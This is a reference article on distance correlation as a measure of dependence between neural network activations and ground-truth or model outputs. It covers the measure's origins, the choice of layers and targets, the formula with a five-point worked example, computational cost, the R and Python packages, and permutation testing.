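# Distance correlation as a measure of dependence between neural network activations and outputs

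## What the score measures and where it came from

Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of paired vectors depend on each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares the distance between each pair of examples in the first set with the distance between the same pair in the second. Statisticians developed it as a general alternative to the ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures only linear relationships between two single numbers. Researchers who study neural networks adopted it later because a network's activations are long vectors, and the relationships among them are rarely linear.

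Suppose a small network estimates the sale price of a flat from the floor area, the age of the building and the distance to the city centre. These three numbers feed a hidden layer of four units, and the four units feed one output, the estimated price. Running 200 flats through the network gives a table with one row per flat. Four columns hold the activation, which is the vector of four numbers that the hidden layer produces, and a fifth holds the target output, which is the quantity to score the activation against. The layer width, meaning the number of units in the layer, is four here and may be several thousand in a large language model, but the table has the same form. Distance correlation measures how strongly the four activation columns, taken together, and the target column depend on each other.

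### Ground truth or the network's own output

The right-hand column could hold either the price at which each flat sold, which is the ground truth, or the price the network estimated, which is its output. The score measures the dependence between the activations and whichever of these the researcher chose. The arithmetic is the same for both, so a published score alone doesn't show which one was used.

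A score against real sale prices concerns what the layer carries about the housing market. It can come out low, for instance because the training went badly. A score against the network's own estimates is a stranger thing, because the architecture settles part of the answer in advance. The network computes its estimate from the four hidden numbers and nothing else, so the activation fixes the estimate completely, and the two must be dependent unless every flat gets the same price. What the score can still describe is the shape of the relationship: how closely distances between activations track distances between estimates. A network that priced every flat wrongly could do very well on it. (The argument is weaker where information can reach the output by a route around the layer, as it does through skip connections, or where the network draws its output at random.)

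A score can depend on whether activations are compared with the model's outputs or with the ground truth. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested five language models on whether they could judge the security of Python code. Their yes-or-no answers on 152 held-out samples were right 49 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Small classifiers given the models' activations were right 72 to 77% of the time. The activations therefore depended on the ground truth, while the models' answers hardly did. Scoring those activations only against the answers would have missed the security information. A published score is therefore hard to judge without knowing which target it used. *A Distance Correlation-Based Approach to Characterize the Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Salazar and Banerjee, 2023), for example, used the ground truth.

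### Dependence is more than correlation

Two random quantities X and Y are independent when learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. This means that P(X in A and Y in B) = P(X in A) × P(Y in B) for all sets A and B. If the equation fails for any pair of sets, even slightly, X and Y are dependent. For example, as X rises, Y might rise on average, or it might keep the same average but become more spread out.

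The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's, covers much less ground. It multiplies each example's deviation from the mean of x by its deviation from the mean of y, averages the products, and divides by the two standard deviations. Take five values of x placed symmetrically around zero, and let y = x²:

| x | y = x² | x minus its mean (0) | y minus its mean (2) | product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
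| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The products add up to zero, so the Pearson correlation is zero, although x determines y exactly. This happens whenever x is symmetric around zero, because each product on the left of the parabola cancels the matching one on the right. The population distance correlation, by contrast, is about 0.49 when x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 (calculated for this reference).

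A hidden unit could easily behave like this parabola. If it gave large values for very cheap and very expensive flats and small values for those in between, its Pearson correlation with price might be close to zero. In a wide layer, information about the target may also be carried by a combination of units. Suppose that two units each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and that the target is their product. The pair determines the target exactly, although each unit alone is independent of it. Coefficients computed one unit at a time, Pearson's or any other, would not reveal this dependence, but a measure that takes the whole activation vector at once can.

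In simulations, distance correlation can detect dependence that Pearson correlation misses. Newton (2009), in *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo*, drew 500 points from each of six oddly shaped distributions. Pearson correlation was essentially zero in all six, although five contained dependence. A test based on distance covariance, the unnormalised form of distance correlation, gave small p-values for only those five. Edelmann, Fokianos and Pitsillou (2017), in *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation*, describe a sample of 1,000 that mixes three subgroups, one with a positive relationship, one with a negative relationship and one with none. Over the whole sample, Pearson correlation was close to zero and distance correlation was well above it.

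### What one gains by not training a model

The more familiar way to find out what information a layer contains is to train a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a probe as a classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the activations. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not in its training data. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the units, while a probe with hidden layers can detect more complicated relationships. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the practice to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

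A probe is a model that someone has to configure. The code-security experiment used cross-validation to choose the layer, one of four ways of pooling activations over the text, and one of three regularisation strengths. If a probe fails, the layer may lack the information, or the probe may have been the wrong type of model or had too few training examples.

Distance correlation requires no fitting, so there are no weights to learn, no regularisation to tune, and no need to split the data into training and test sets. Székely and Rizzo (2009) note in *Brownian distance covariance* that the statistics require no matrix inversion or parameter estimation and can be computed from as few as two examples in any dimension. The two vectors can differ in length, so a four-number activation can be compared with a single price, and the relationship between them can take any form.

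Distance correlation can be computed from a handful of examples in a wide layer, but the result can be badly misleading. The method compares examples by straight-line distance, so a unit whose values vary widely counts for more than one whose values barely move, regardless of which matters to the target. Unlike a probe's accuracy, the score does not directly measure how well the activations predict the target. With either method, a strong relationship between activations and target does not establish that the network uses it.

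### From a rank test to a general measure

The idea of replacing signed differences with distances predates the name "distance correlation". Feuerverger (1993), in *A Consistent Test for Bivariate Dependence*, wanted a test that would detect any kind of dependence between two single-number variables, given enough data. The standard correlation tests fail when y rises and then falls as x increases.

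Feuerverger motivated the new test partly by starting from ordinary covariance. Up to a constant, covariance is the average, over pairs of examples, of the difference in x times the difference in y. On the parabola, the pair x = −2 and x = −1 contributes −3 and its mirror image, x = 2 and x = 1, contributes +3, so they cancel. Taking the absolute value of each difference turns it into a distance, and both pairs then contribute +3. The terms no longer cancel, but their sum is also positive for independent data, so Feuerverger subtracted a correction for the value expected under independence. The test used ranks, rescaled to look like draws from a normal distribution, in place of the raw values. Feuerverger also noted analytical difficulties beyond two dimensions.

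Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, gave the measure its general form and its name. Their definition applies to vectors X and Y of any dimensions, even different ones. It starts from characteristic functions, which are transforms that encode an entire probability distribution. X and Y are independent exactly when the characteristic function of the pair equals the product of the separate ones. Distance covariance measures the difference between the pair's function and that product, using a weighted integral over all frequencies. With the paper's choice of weighting, the integral reduces to simple arithmetic on pairwise distances for a sample of data. Dividing distance covariance by a measure of each variable's spread gives distance correlation.

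There were practical reasons to develop distance correlation. Classical tests such as Wilks' lambda do not apply when the vectors have more dimensions than there are examples, as often happens with activations from a wide layer. Multivariate tests based on ranks avoid some of the classical assumptions but are poor at detecting relationships that change direction. Newton, who invited the 2009 discussion paper on distance correlation, thought earlier valid measures were too complicated for everyday use. He considered the new one simple enough to explain to a colleague in a lift.

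### The move into deep learning

Some deep learning researchers have used distance correlation during training. In *DisCo Fever*, Kasieczka and Shih (2020) trained classifiers to recognise the jets, or sprays of particles, that W bosons produce in a collider. They penalised distance correlation between the classifier's output and the jet's mass so that selecting events would not distort the mass distribution. This method performed as well as adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the mass from the classifier's output. It added only one hyperparameter, while adversarial training more than doubled the number of hyperparameters.

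Privacy researchers also use distance correlation, because an organisation that shares a layer's activations may reveal the raw data behind them. *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (2020) used it to measure this leakage, as earlier work on image networks had done, and found values of 0.89 between the raw input and the most exposed channels after two convolutional layers, and 0.86 after three. In *NoPeek*, Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce the leakage by training networks to keep the distance correlation between input and shared activations low while still classifying accurately.

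Later studies used distance correlation to analyze trained models. In *Data Compression and Inference in Cosmology with Self-Supervised Machine Learning*, Akhmetzhanova, Mishra-Sharma and Dvorkin (2023) measured the distance correlation between a network's learned 32-number summaries and the strength of simulated matter fluctuations at each length scale. The score fell at small scales if the network had been trained to ignore an effect confined to those scales, and rose there if it had not. An estimate of mutual information, which required training another network, followed a similar pattern. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) used distance correlation, among other measures, to compare the internal representations of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins.

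In *Do Models Hear Like Us?*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of 12 audio language models with EEG recordings of people listening to speech. They used eight measures, including distance correlation, and the ranking of the models depended heavily on the measure. In the recordings of people listening to *Alice in Wonderland*, the larger of two Ultravox models had the highest distance correlation, 0.47, but the lowest score on a measure that compares the rank order of dissimilarities. GLM-4-Voice scored highest on that measure and second lowest on distance correlation, with 0.30.

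### Two properties that people over-read

Papers that use distance correlation nearly always quote two properties from Székely and colleagues. It is zero only if the variables are independent, and it lies between 0 and 1. Both properties hold if the variables have finite means, but they justify fewer conclusions than many users suppose.

The zero property concerns the population distance correlation, R, which belongs to the full probability distribution and is never observed. A sample of 200 flats gives only an estimate, the sample distance correlation R_n, which can mislead. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which applies the measure to the judgements of different raters, infers from the theorem that it "will detect any departure from independence". That is too strong for any finite sample, because a weak relationship can go unnoticed when there are few examples. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence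 Synthesis* (2026) words this better, describing detection as "subject to finite-sample power".

A sample distance correlation of 1 requires one set of vectors to be a copy of the other, up to shifting, uniform rescaling, rotation and reflection. *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024) wrongly describes the score as zero for independent vectors and one for dependent ones. In the parabola example, the variables are completely dependent, but the score is 0.49. Most real scores fall between 0 and 1, such as the 0.30 of GLM-4-Voice or the 0.89 of the leaking channels, and the conditions for scoring exactly 0 or 1 don't explain what those values mean.

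## Computing the score from activations and outputs

Distance correlation is computed from a table with one activation vector and one target per row, like the one for the 200 flats, but most networks' activations don't come in that form. The analyst has to choose the examples and the layer, reduce each example's activations to a single vector, express the target as numbers and decide whether to rescale the units. These choices change the distances between examples, and the score depends only on those distances, so two careful analysts can get quite different scores from the same network.

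### Examples and layer

For the network that prices flats, each flat is an example. With other data, researchers have more choice about what counts as an example. Yang and colleagues used each time step of an EEG recording, while Salazar and Banerjee used overlapping windows of 20 consecutive values from a time series. In both cases neighbouring examples resemble each other, which makes the standard test of independence unreliable.

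The choice of examples also determines which relationship the score describes. Suppose the 200 flats come from one expensive city and one cheap one. A layer that only distinguishes the two cities will get a high score against price, even if it has no information about price differences within either city. Scoring each city separately removes that effect. Similarly, Kasieczka and Shih computed their training penalty only over the background jets in each batch, leaving out the jets from W bosons.

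If the target is the ground truth, the inputs should be new to the network. The network may have memorised the answers to its training examples, and its activations would then show a dependence that disappears on new inputs. In *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, Zhen, Meng and colleagues scored image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the validation images, which the networks had not been trained on.

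Many studies use the last hidden layer, as Edamadaka and colleagues did for their scientific models and Zhen and colleagues did for their image classifiers. Nearly every architecture has such a layer, and the output is usually a simple function of it. Scoring every layer on the same examples makes more sense when the goal is to find where in the network some information appears or fades.

The score also depends on exactly where the activations are measured. The ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative values with zero, so two vectors that differ only in their negative values become identical. A normalisation step that gives all vectors about the same length removes any information carried by the length. A description such as "layer 12" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the values come from before or after these operations.

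### One vector per example

The flat-pricing network produces one vector per flat. A language model produces one for every token (a word or part of a word), and an image network produces one for every location in a grid. The formula needs one vector per example, and these vectors must all have the same length.

For a language model that reads from left to right, the simplest choice is the activation vector at the last token. Only that position has access to the whole text, and the model computes the next word from it, so this vector suits a target taken from the model's own output. It is riskier for a property of the whole text, because the model may encode that information at earlier positions and make little use of it at the last token.

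Averaging the activation vectors over all positions avoids having to guess which position holds the information, but it can dilute the signal. If only one position in a 100-token text carries the signal and every position adds independent noise of the same size, averaging divides the signal by 100 but the noise by only 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio is ten times lower than at that position. If all 100 positions carry the same signal, averaging preserves it and still divides the noise by 10. Averaging therefore suits properties of the whole text, such as its language or topic, better than a detail mentioned once. When the researcher knows which token matters, such as a function name in code, using the vector at that token works better than averaging.

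Image networks raise the same problem. A layer with 256 channels on a 14 × 14 grid produces 50,176 numbers. Keeping all of them preserves location, but two pictures of the same cat, one shifted slightly to the left, may then have activations that are far apart. Averaging each channel over the grid leaves 256 numbers that barely change with the shift, which helps if the target is the kind of animal but hurts if it is the animal's position.

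Treating every token as a separate example turns a few hundred texts into many thousands of rows. This makes sense when the target has its own value at each token, such as the part of speech. If the target belongs to the whole text, the same value repeats hundreds of times, and the effective sample is much smaller than the number of rows.

Trying several of these options and reporting the highest score will exaggerate the dependence. It is safer to choose the method in advance or report all the results.

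### Coding the target

A single number such as a sale price needs no coding, but its scale affects the score. If one flat sells for €5 million and the rest for €200,000 to €400,000, the distances from that flat to the others will dominate the calculation. Taking logarithms makes equal ratios of price equally far apart, which is often closer to what people mean by similar prices. The rank-based scores that Feuerverger used reduce the influence of extreme values even more. Both methods stretch the target unevenly, which changes the distance correlation.

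A classifier's output can be probabilities or logits, the unbounded numbers from which the network computes the probabilities. With two classes, moving from a probability of 0.99 to 0.9999 changes the probability by about 0.01 and the difference between the logits by 4.6. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the probability by 0.1 and the logit difference by 0.41. Probabilities therefore emphasise cases where the network is undecided, while logits emphasise degrees of confidence. Adding a constant to all of an example's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but can alter its distance from other examples, so it is sensible to subtract each example's mean logit first. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most are irrelevant to a given question. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" is a better target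 than the whole list.

Ground-truth class labels have no natural distances between them. Numbering them 1, 2, 3 would put class 1 closer to class 2 than to class 3, which is wrong unless the classes have an order. The usual solution is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Any two different classes are then √2 apart. Setting the distance to 0 for the same class and 1 for different classes gives the same score, because multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the distance correlation.

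With two classes, the squared score simplifies to p(1 − p) × D divided by the distance standard deviation of the activations, a measure of their overall spread (derived for this reference). Here p is the share of examples in one class, and D is twice the average distance between activations from different classes, minus the average distances within the two classes, counting each example's zero distance to itself. The score is high when activations from different classes lie further apart than activations from the same class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for equal classes and about 0.01 when one class makes up 1% of the examples. A layer can separate a rare class cleanly and still score low, because most of its variation is unrelated to that class.

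Zhen and colleagues first tried one-hot labels for ImageNet but judged them too coarse, since they make a cat as different from a dog as from an aeroplane. They replaced each label with a vector for the class name from BERT, a language model that places related names close together. With these labels, the score measures how well distances between activations match distances between the names in BERT. ResNet-152, an image network with 82.5% accuracy, scored about 0.02, while the much shallower ResNet-18, with 69.8% accuracy, scored about 0.025. They suggest that the deeper network concentrates on local structure at the expense of linguistic information. They may be right, but the lower score doesn't show that ResNet-152 separates the classes less well, because a network could keep all 1,000 classes apart in an arrangement unrelated to language.

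### Whether to standardise the units

Multiplying the whole activation vector by a constant or rotating it doesn't change the distance correlation, but rescaling the units separately does. A unit with a standard deviation of 30 contributes as much to the average squared distance as 900 units with a standard deviation of 1. Language models often have a few units with such large standard deviations, and the score may then depend almost entirely on those few.

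Standardising each unit, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes all units count equally, but there are good reasons not to do it automatically. The next layer receives the raw values, and a unit may vary widely because it matters. Standardising also magnifies units that barely vary and may contain only noise. It can also create outliers. If a unit is zero except for three identical spikes in 10,000 examples, each spike will be about 58 standard deviations above the mean.

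A more thorough option is whitening, which also removes the correlations between units. Edelmann and colleagues describe a version of distance correlation that uses whitening. It stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the activations and is still zero only under independence. However, whitening requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is a problem for wide layers. If the layer has at least as many units as there are examples, whitening with the pseudo-inverse will generally place all examples at exactly the same distance from one another (derived for this reference), so the result would depend only on the target.

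It takes little compute to calculate the score on both raw and standardised units. If the two results differ greatly, the scaling of the units is driving one of them, and a list of the units' standard deviations will usually show which units are responsible. Standardising the input data does not equalise the scales of the hidden units. Salazar and Banerjee, for example, standardised their time series before training, but the 64 hidden units of their network may still differ in scale.

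### The formula

Let x_1, …, x_n be the activation vectors of n examples and y_1, …, y_n their targets. The sample distance correlation R_n, which estimates the population value that characteristic functions define, takes five steps:

1. **Distances.** a_ij is the straight-line distance between x_i and x_j, and b_ij is the distance between y_i and y_j. This gives two n × n matrices with zeros on the diagonal.
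2. **Double-centring.** A_ij = a_ij − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of the whole matrix). B_ij comes from b_ij in the same way.
3. **Squared distance covariance.** V²(x, y) = (1/n²) Σ A_ij B_ij, where the sum runs over all n² entries, including the diagonal.
4. **Squared distance variances.** V²(x, x) = (1/n²) Σ A_ij² and V²(y, y) = (1/n²) Σ B_ij².
5. **Distance correlation.** R_n² = V²(x, y) / √(V²(x, x) × V²(y, y)), and R_n is the square root of that. If either variance is zero, because all activations or all targets are the same, the score is zero by definition.

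Double-centring, like the correction in Feuerverger's test, deals with the positive total that raw distances give even for unrelated data. Part of each distance reflects how far an example lies from everything else. An unusual flat, for example, has large distances to all other flats. Double-centring subtracts the distance expected for a pair given how remote each member is, which is the row mean plus the column mean minus the overall mean. What remains is positive for pairs that are further apart than expected and negative for pairs that are closer. Every row and column of the new matrix adds up to zero. The products in step 3 are then positive where activations and targets deviate in the same direction and negative where they deviate in opposite directions.

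The distances in step 1 must not be squared. Edelmann and colleagues allow distances raised to any power between 0 and 2, except 2 itself. With squared distances, A_ij becomes −2 times the product of the two examples' deviations from the mean, and the measure detects only linear relationships. This mistake is easy to make because some distance routines return squared distances to save time.

### Five examples by hand

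The five-point parabola, for which Pearson's coefficient is zero, is small enough to work through. A single-unit layer produces the values (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), and the targets are (4, 1, 0, 1, 4).

Take examples 1 and 5. Their activations are 4 apart. Each lies 2 from the others on average, counting the zero distance to itself, and the overall mean is 1.6, so the expected distance is 2 + 2 − 1.6 = 2.4. The centred entry is 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. Doing this for every pair gives the matrix A:

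| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −2.4 |

The targets of examples 1 and 5 are identical, so their distance is 0, against an expected 2 + 2 − 1.76 = 2.24. The full matrix B is:

| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
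| 1 | −2.24 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.36 | −2.24 |
| 2 | 1.36 | −1.04 | −0.64 | −1.04 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.76 | −0.64 | −2.24 | −0.64 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.36 | −1.04 | −0.64 | −1.04 | 1.36 |
| 5 | −2.24 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.36 | −2.24 |

The 25 products of matching entries sum to ΣAB = 11.2, and the sums of squares are ΣA² = 30.4 and ΣB² = 58.24. Dividing each by n² = 25 gives a squared distance covariance of 0.448 and squared distance variances of 1.216 and 2.330. So R_n² = 0.448 / √(1.216 × 2.330) ≈ 0.266, and R_n ≈ 0.516. If step 1 had used squared distances, ΣAB would have been exactly zero, like the Pearson correlation.

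The score of 0.516 isn't evidence that distance correlation has detected the parabola, because the positive score comes entirely from comparing each example with itself. Entries on the diagonal of A and B are never positive, since an example is always at least as close to itself as expected, so their products can never lower the score. Here the five diagonal products add up to 15.04 and the other twenty to −3.84. Averaged over all 120 orderings of the targets, R_n² is 0.42, higher than the 0.27 for the correct order (calculated for this reference). In larger samples the diagonal matters much less, and the bias-corrected version leaves it out.

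The scale of the units can also change the score. Using the same numbers (again calculated for this reference), suppose the layer has two units, one an exact copy of the target and the other with values (−20, −10, 0, 10, 20). The copy alone would score 1. With both units on their raw scales, R_n is 0.53, because the large unit accounts for nearly all of the distance. Standardising both units raises R_n to 0.85.

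### R or R²

The value 0.516 is the square root of 0.266, and publications use the name "distance correlation" for both quantities. Székely and colleagues, and later Edelmann and colleagues, use it for the root, R. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) defines distance correlation without the final root, which makes it R². So does *Reshaping reservoirs with unsupervised Hebbian adaptation*, which applies the measure to pairs of neurons and writes it as dCor. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, avoids the confusion by calling its formula the squared distance correlation.

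Sometimes one paper uses both R and R². Salazar and Banerjee give the formula for R² but write their results as R. Zhen and colleagues average a quantity called dCor over batches of data and call the average R², so a score of 0.04 in Zhen and colleagues' paper could mean an R of 0.04 or 0.2. Published code can help show which one was computed. For example, the listing by Vepakomma and colleagues takes all the square roots, so it computes R.

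The choice between R and R² also affects how large an improvement looks. In *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to make its units less dependent on one another. The average R² between one unit and the rest, which they label separately from R, fell from 0.409 to 0.038, more than tenfold. The square roots of those averages are 0.64 and 0.19, a little over a threefold drop.

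### Cost and mini-batches

Computing distance correlation requires comparing every pair of examples, so doubling the sample quadruples the work. Zhen and colleagues note that, for n examples, the time grows with n² times the layer width and the memory grows with n². At 8 bytes per entry, one distance matrix takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 examples and 20 gigabytes for 50,000. The calculation needs two such matrices, one for the activations and one for the outputs.

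A program can compute the squared distance covariance exactly without storing a full distance matrix, using an equivalent formula from Edelmann and colleagues. The formula adds the mean of a_ij × b_ij to the product of the two overall means, then subtracts twice the average product of matching row means. For the five examples this gives 3.36 + 2.816 − 5.728 = 0.448, as before. The program can compute the distances one block at a time, add them to running totals and discard them, though this takes no less time.

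Faster exact methods exist when both variables are single numbers. *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (2014) adapted an algorithm for Kendall's rank correlation, and *A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation* (Chaudhuri and Hu, 2018) used a method based on merge sort. The running time of both grows as n log n. Both methods rely on sorting the values, which is possible for numbers but not vectors, and then use running totals in place of most individual comparisons. They help when scoring one unit at a time against a single-number target, but not when scoring a whole layer.

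For vectors, random projections give an approximation. The method projects the activations and the targets onto random directions, which turns each vector into a single number, and then applies the fast method. It repeats this for K projections and averages the resulting covariances, with a correction for dimension. The time grows with K × n log n, so 50,000 examples and 50 projections take roughly 40 million steps instead of 2.5 billion pairs. The approximation adds some random error, which shrinks as K grows.

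Researchers who use distance correlation during training usually compute it on mini-batches, the small groups of examples that a network processes at one time. Kasieczka and Shih used single mini-batches. Zhen and colleagues also averaged over mini-batches when they measured finished networks, which is more questionable. Each batch gives a score that is too high, for the reason shown in the five-point example, and averaging the scores reduces the noise but not the excess. For two independent, normally distributed scalars, R_n² averages about 3.2/n (a large-sample approximation calculated for this reference). This is 0.00006 when 50,000 examples are scored together, but 0.025 for batches of 128, however many batches are averaged. The excess is larger with wide layers.

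*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a better method to compare layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a related measure that also compares examples pair by pair. Its mini-batch version of CKA uses unbiased estimates of the underlying quantities and converges to the value for the full dataset. The same approach should work for distance correlation. It would average the unbiased estimates of the squared distance covariance and the two distance variances over all batches, and divide only at the end.

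### Software

The R package *energy* (Rizzo and Szekely, 2024) and the Python package dcor provide the functions needed for most uses. `dcor` is also the name of a function in *energy*. The table matches the two packages' functions, following dcor's *Comparison with R's 'energy'*, and adds results calculated for this reference for the five examples above.

| Quantity | Python | R | Five examples |
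|---|---|---|---|
| R_n | `dcor.distance_correlation(x, y)` | `dcor(x, y)` | 0.516 |
| R_n² | `dcor.distance_correlation_sqr(x, y)` | `dcor(x, y)^2` | 0.266 |
| Bias-corrected, estimates R² | `dcor.u_distance_correlation_sqr(x, y)` | `bcdcor(x, y)` | −0.408 |

Running the five examples through unfamiliar code and comparing the results with the last column will show which of the three quantities the code returns.

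dcor expects one example per row and one unit per column. Some papers, including that of Salazar and Banerjee, write their matrices the other way round. A transposed matrix usually causes an error, but if the number of examples happens to equal the layer width, the program will return a meaningless score without complaint. By default dcor switches to a fast method only if both variables are single numbers, there are more than three examples and the distances are not raised to a power.

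The R package accepts precomputed distance matrices, which is convenient for 0/1 distances between classes. The main Python functions do not, so Python users can supply one-hot vectors or centre the matrices with `dcor.double_centered` and multiply them with `dcor.mean_product`. Code that computes its own distances often uses the shortcut |x_i|² + |x_j|² − 2 x_i·x_j for the squared distance, but rounding can make the result slightly negative for nearly identical activations. Vepakomma and colleagues set a lower limit on the value before taking the square root. Large models often store activations as 16-bit numbers. Converting them to at least 32 bits before computing distances avoids most of the rounding error.

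## What a score of zero shows, and how to test for it

Székely and colleagues proved that, for variables with finite means, the population distance correlation R is zero if and only if the variables are independent, so dependence of any shape gives an R above zero. The sample estimate R_n is practically never zero for real activations, so an analyst needs a test to judge whether a score is compatible with independence.

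The condition on means requires the average length of each vector to be finite. Activations rarely violate this condition, but some theoretical distributions do because extreme values are so common that the average does not converge. For those distributions, Székely and colleagues suggest raising the distances to a power below 1 or transforming the variables to keep them within fixed limits.

### Why zero means independence

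The proof uses characteristic functions. For a single-number variable X and a number t, called a frequency, multiplying each value of X by t gives an angle, which corresponds to a point on a circle of radius 1. The characteristic function of X at t is the average position of these points, written f_X(t) = E[e^(itX)], where E is the average and e^(itX) is the point on the circle. The average at a single frequency gives little information about the distribution of X, since values whose angles differ by a full turn correspond to the same point. The averages at all frequencies together determine the distribution.

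For an activation vector, t is a vector of the same length and the dot product t·X replaces tX. The joint characteristic function of X and Y uses two frequencies at once: f_XY(t, s) = E[e^(i(t·X + s·Y))]. X and Y are independent exactly when f_XY(t, s) = f_X(t) × f_Y(s) for every t and s. The squared distance covariance adds up the squared failures of this equation:

V²(X, Y) = ∫ |f_XY(t, s) − f_X(t) f_Y(s)|² w(t, s) dt ds

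The squared difference is never negative and the weight w is always positive, so the integral is zero only if the two sides agree at every frequency, which means that X and Y are independent. Dividing by the distance variances gives R², which is zero in the same cases. By definition, a constant variable scores zero, which is consistent with the theorem because a constant is independent of everything.

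The weight is 1 / (c_p c_q |t|^(1+p) |s|^(1+q)), where p and q are the lengths of the two vectors and c_p and c_q are constants. It grows without limit as either frequency approaches zero. Székely and colleagues explain that if the weight had a finite integral, measuring both variables in ever larger units would push the score towards the squared Pearson correlation. The parabola from the first section has a Pearson correlation of zero, so a change of units could bring its score arbitrarily close to zero. Their weight makes the score independent of the units. It also lets the integral be written in terms of distances, because the integral of (1 − cos(t·x)) / (c_p |t|^(1+p)) over all t is |x|.

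### Which distances keep the property

With some other distances, dependent variables can score zero. Lyons (2011), in *Distance covariance in metric spaces*, found the exact condition for preventing this, which he called strong negative type. For any two distributions of points, red and blue, twice the average red-to-blue distance must be at least the average red-to-red distance plus the average blue-to-blue distance, and the two sides may be equal only if the distributions are the same. If a distance fails this condition, some dependent pair of variables will score zero.

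Straight-line distance meets the condition, and so does the 0/1 distance between class labels. When both variables are categories, Lyons's formula gives the squared distance covariance as the sum, over all combinations of categories, of (share of examples with both − product of the separate shares)². This sum is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

With city-block distance, which adds up the absolute differences unit by unit, dependent variables can score zero in as few as two dimensions. Lyons showed that raising the distance to a power between 0 and 1 fixes this. Cosine distance, which is common in work on language models, has the same problem, because for vectors rescaled to length 1 it is half the squared straight-line distance, and squared distances miss nonlinear dependence. *Asymptotic Behaviour of the Empirical Distance Covariance for Dependent Data* (2020) notes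 that Lyons later corrected his proof that sample values converge to the population value, and that the correction covers straight-line distance but not every distance.

Without double-centring, a score of zero would not imply independence. Lyons reports an example by Székely in which X and Y are dependent although their raw pairwise distances are uncorrelated. Josse and Holmes (2014) point out in *Tests of independence and Beyond* that the Mantel coefficient, which is popular in ecology, correlates two distance matrices without double-centring them. It can therefore be zero even when the variables are dependent.

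### Why the sample score is above zero

The sample version has the same form as the integral above, with averages over the n examples in place of averages over the distribution. It is zero only if the target values occur in the same proportions with each activation value as in the whole sample. This can't happen if all the activations differ and the targets are not all the same, because each activation occurs with just one target. R_n is then positive even if the activations and targets are independent. *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) gives an example in which 30 pairs of independent single numbers scored 0.43.

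It is therefore wrong to state the theorem as "R_n = 0 means independence." Edelmann and colleagues make a related slip when they list the properties of the sample distance covariance and write that it equals zero when the variables are independent. For independent data, R_n approaches zero as the sample grows but does not reach it. A reported score of exactly zero more often comes from a constant variable, such as a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input.

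### The permutation test

A permutation test compares the score with the scores that the same activations and targets produce when the pairing between them is random. It has five steps:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing.
2. Shuffle the targets, so that each activation receives the target of a randomly chosen example.
3. Recompute the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m shuffled scores, for instance 999.
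5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as large as the true one, and call this number b. The p-value is (1 + b) / (1 + m).

Suppose the activations for 200 flats have a distance correlation of 0.21 with the sale prices, and 12 of 999 scores from shuffled data are at least as high. The p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013.

If activations and targets are independent, the true pairing is equivalent to another random pairing, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time. This holds at any layer width and sample size, because whatever inflates the true score also inflates the shuffled ones. It requires the examples to be independent draws from the same distribution.

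Székely and colleagues checked the permutation test's false-positive rate on independent five-number vectors, with 25 to 100 examples and 250 to 400 shuffles. At a nominal rate of 10%, the test rejected independence in 9.6 to 10.7% of 10,000 simulated datasets. In one set of simulations, which used a distribution with such heavy tails that it has no mean, a classical likelihood-ratio test wrongly rejected independence 24 to 31% of the time, while the permutation test stayed close to 10%.

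The added 1s count the true pairing as one of the possible pairings. Many programs leave them out and report b/m. Phipson and Smyth (2010) worked out the consequences in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, using b/m rejects independence 9.5% of the time when the variables are independent. The error shrinks as the number of shuffles grows, but it is still serious when someone runs many tests. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 unrelated genes would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes an equivalent remedy: include the unshuffled order among the shuffles and use the plain proportion.

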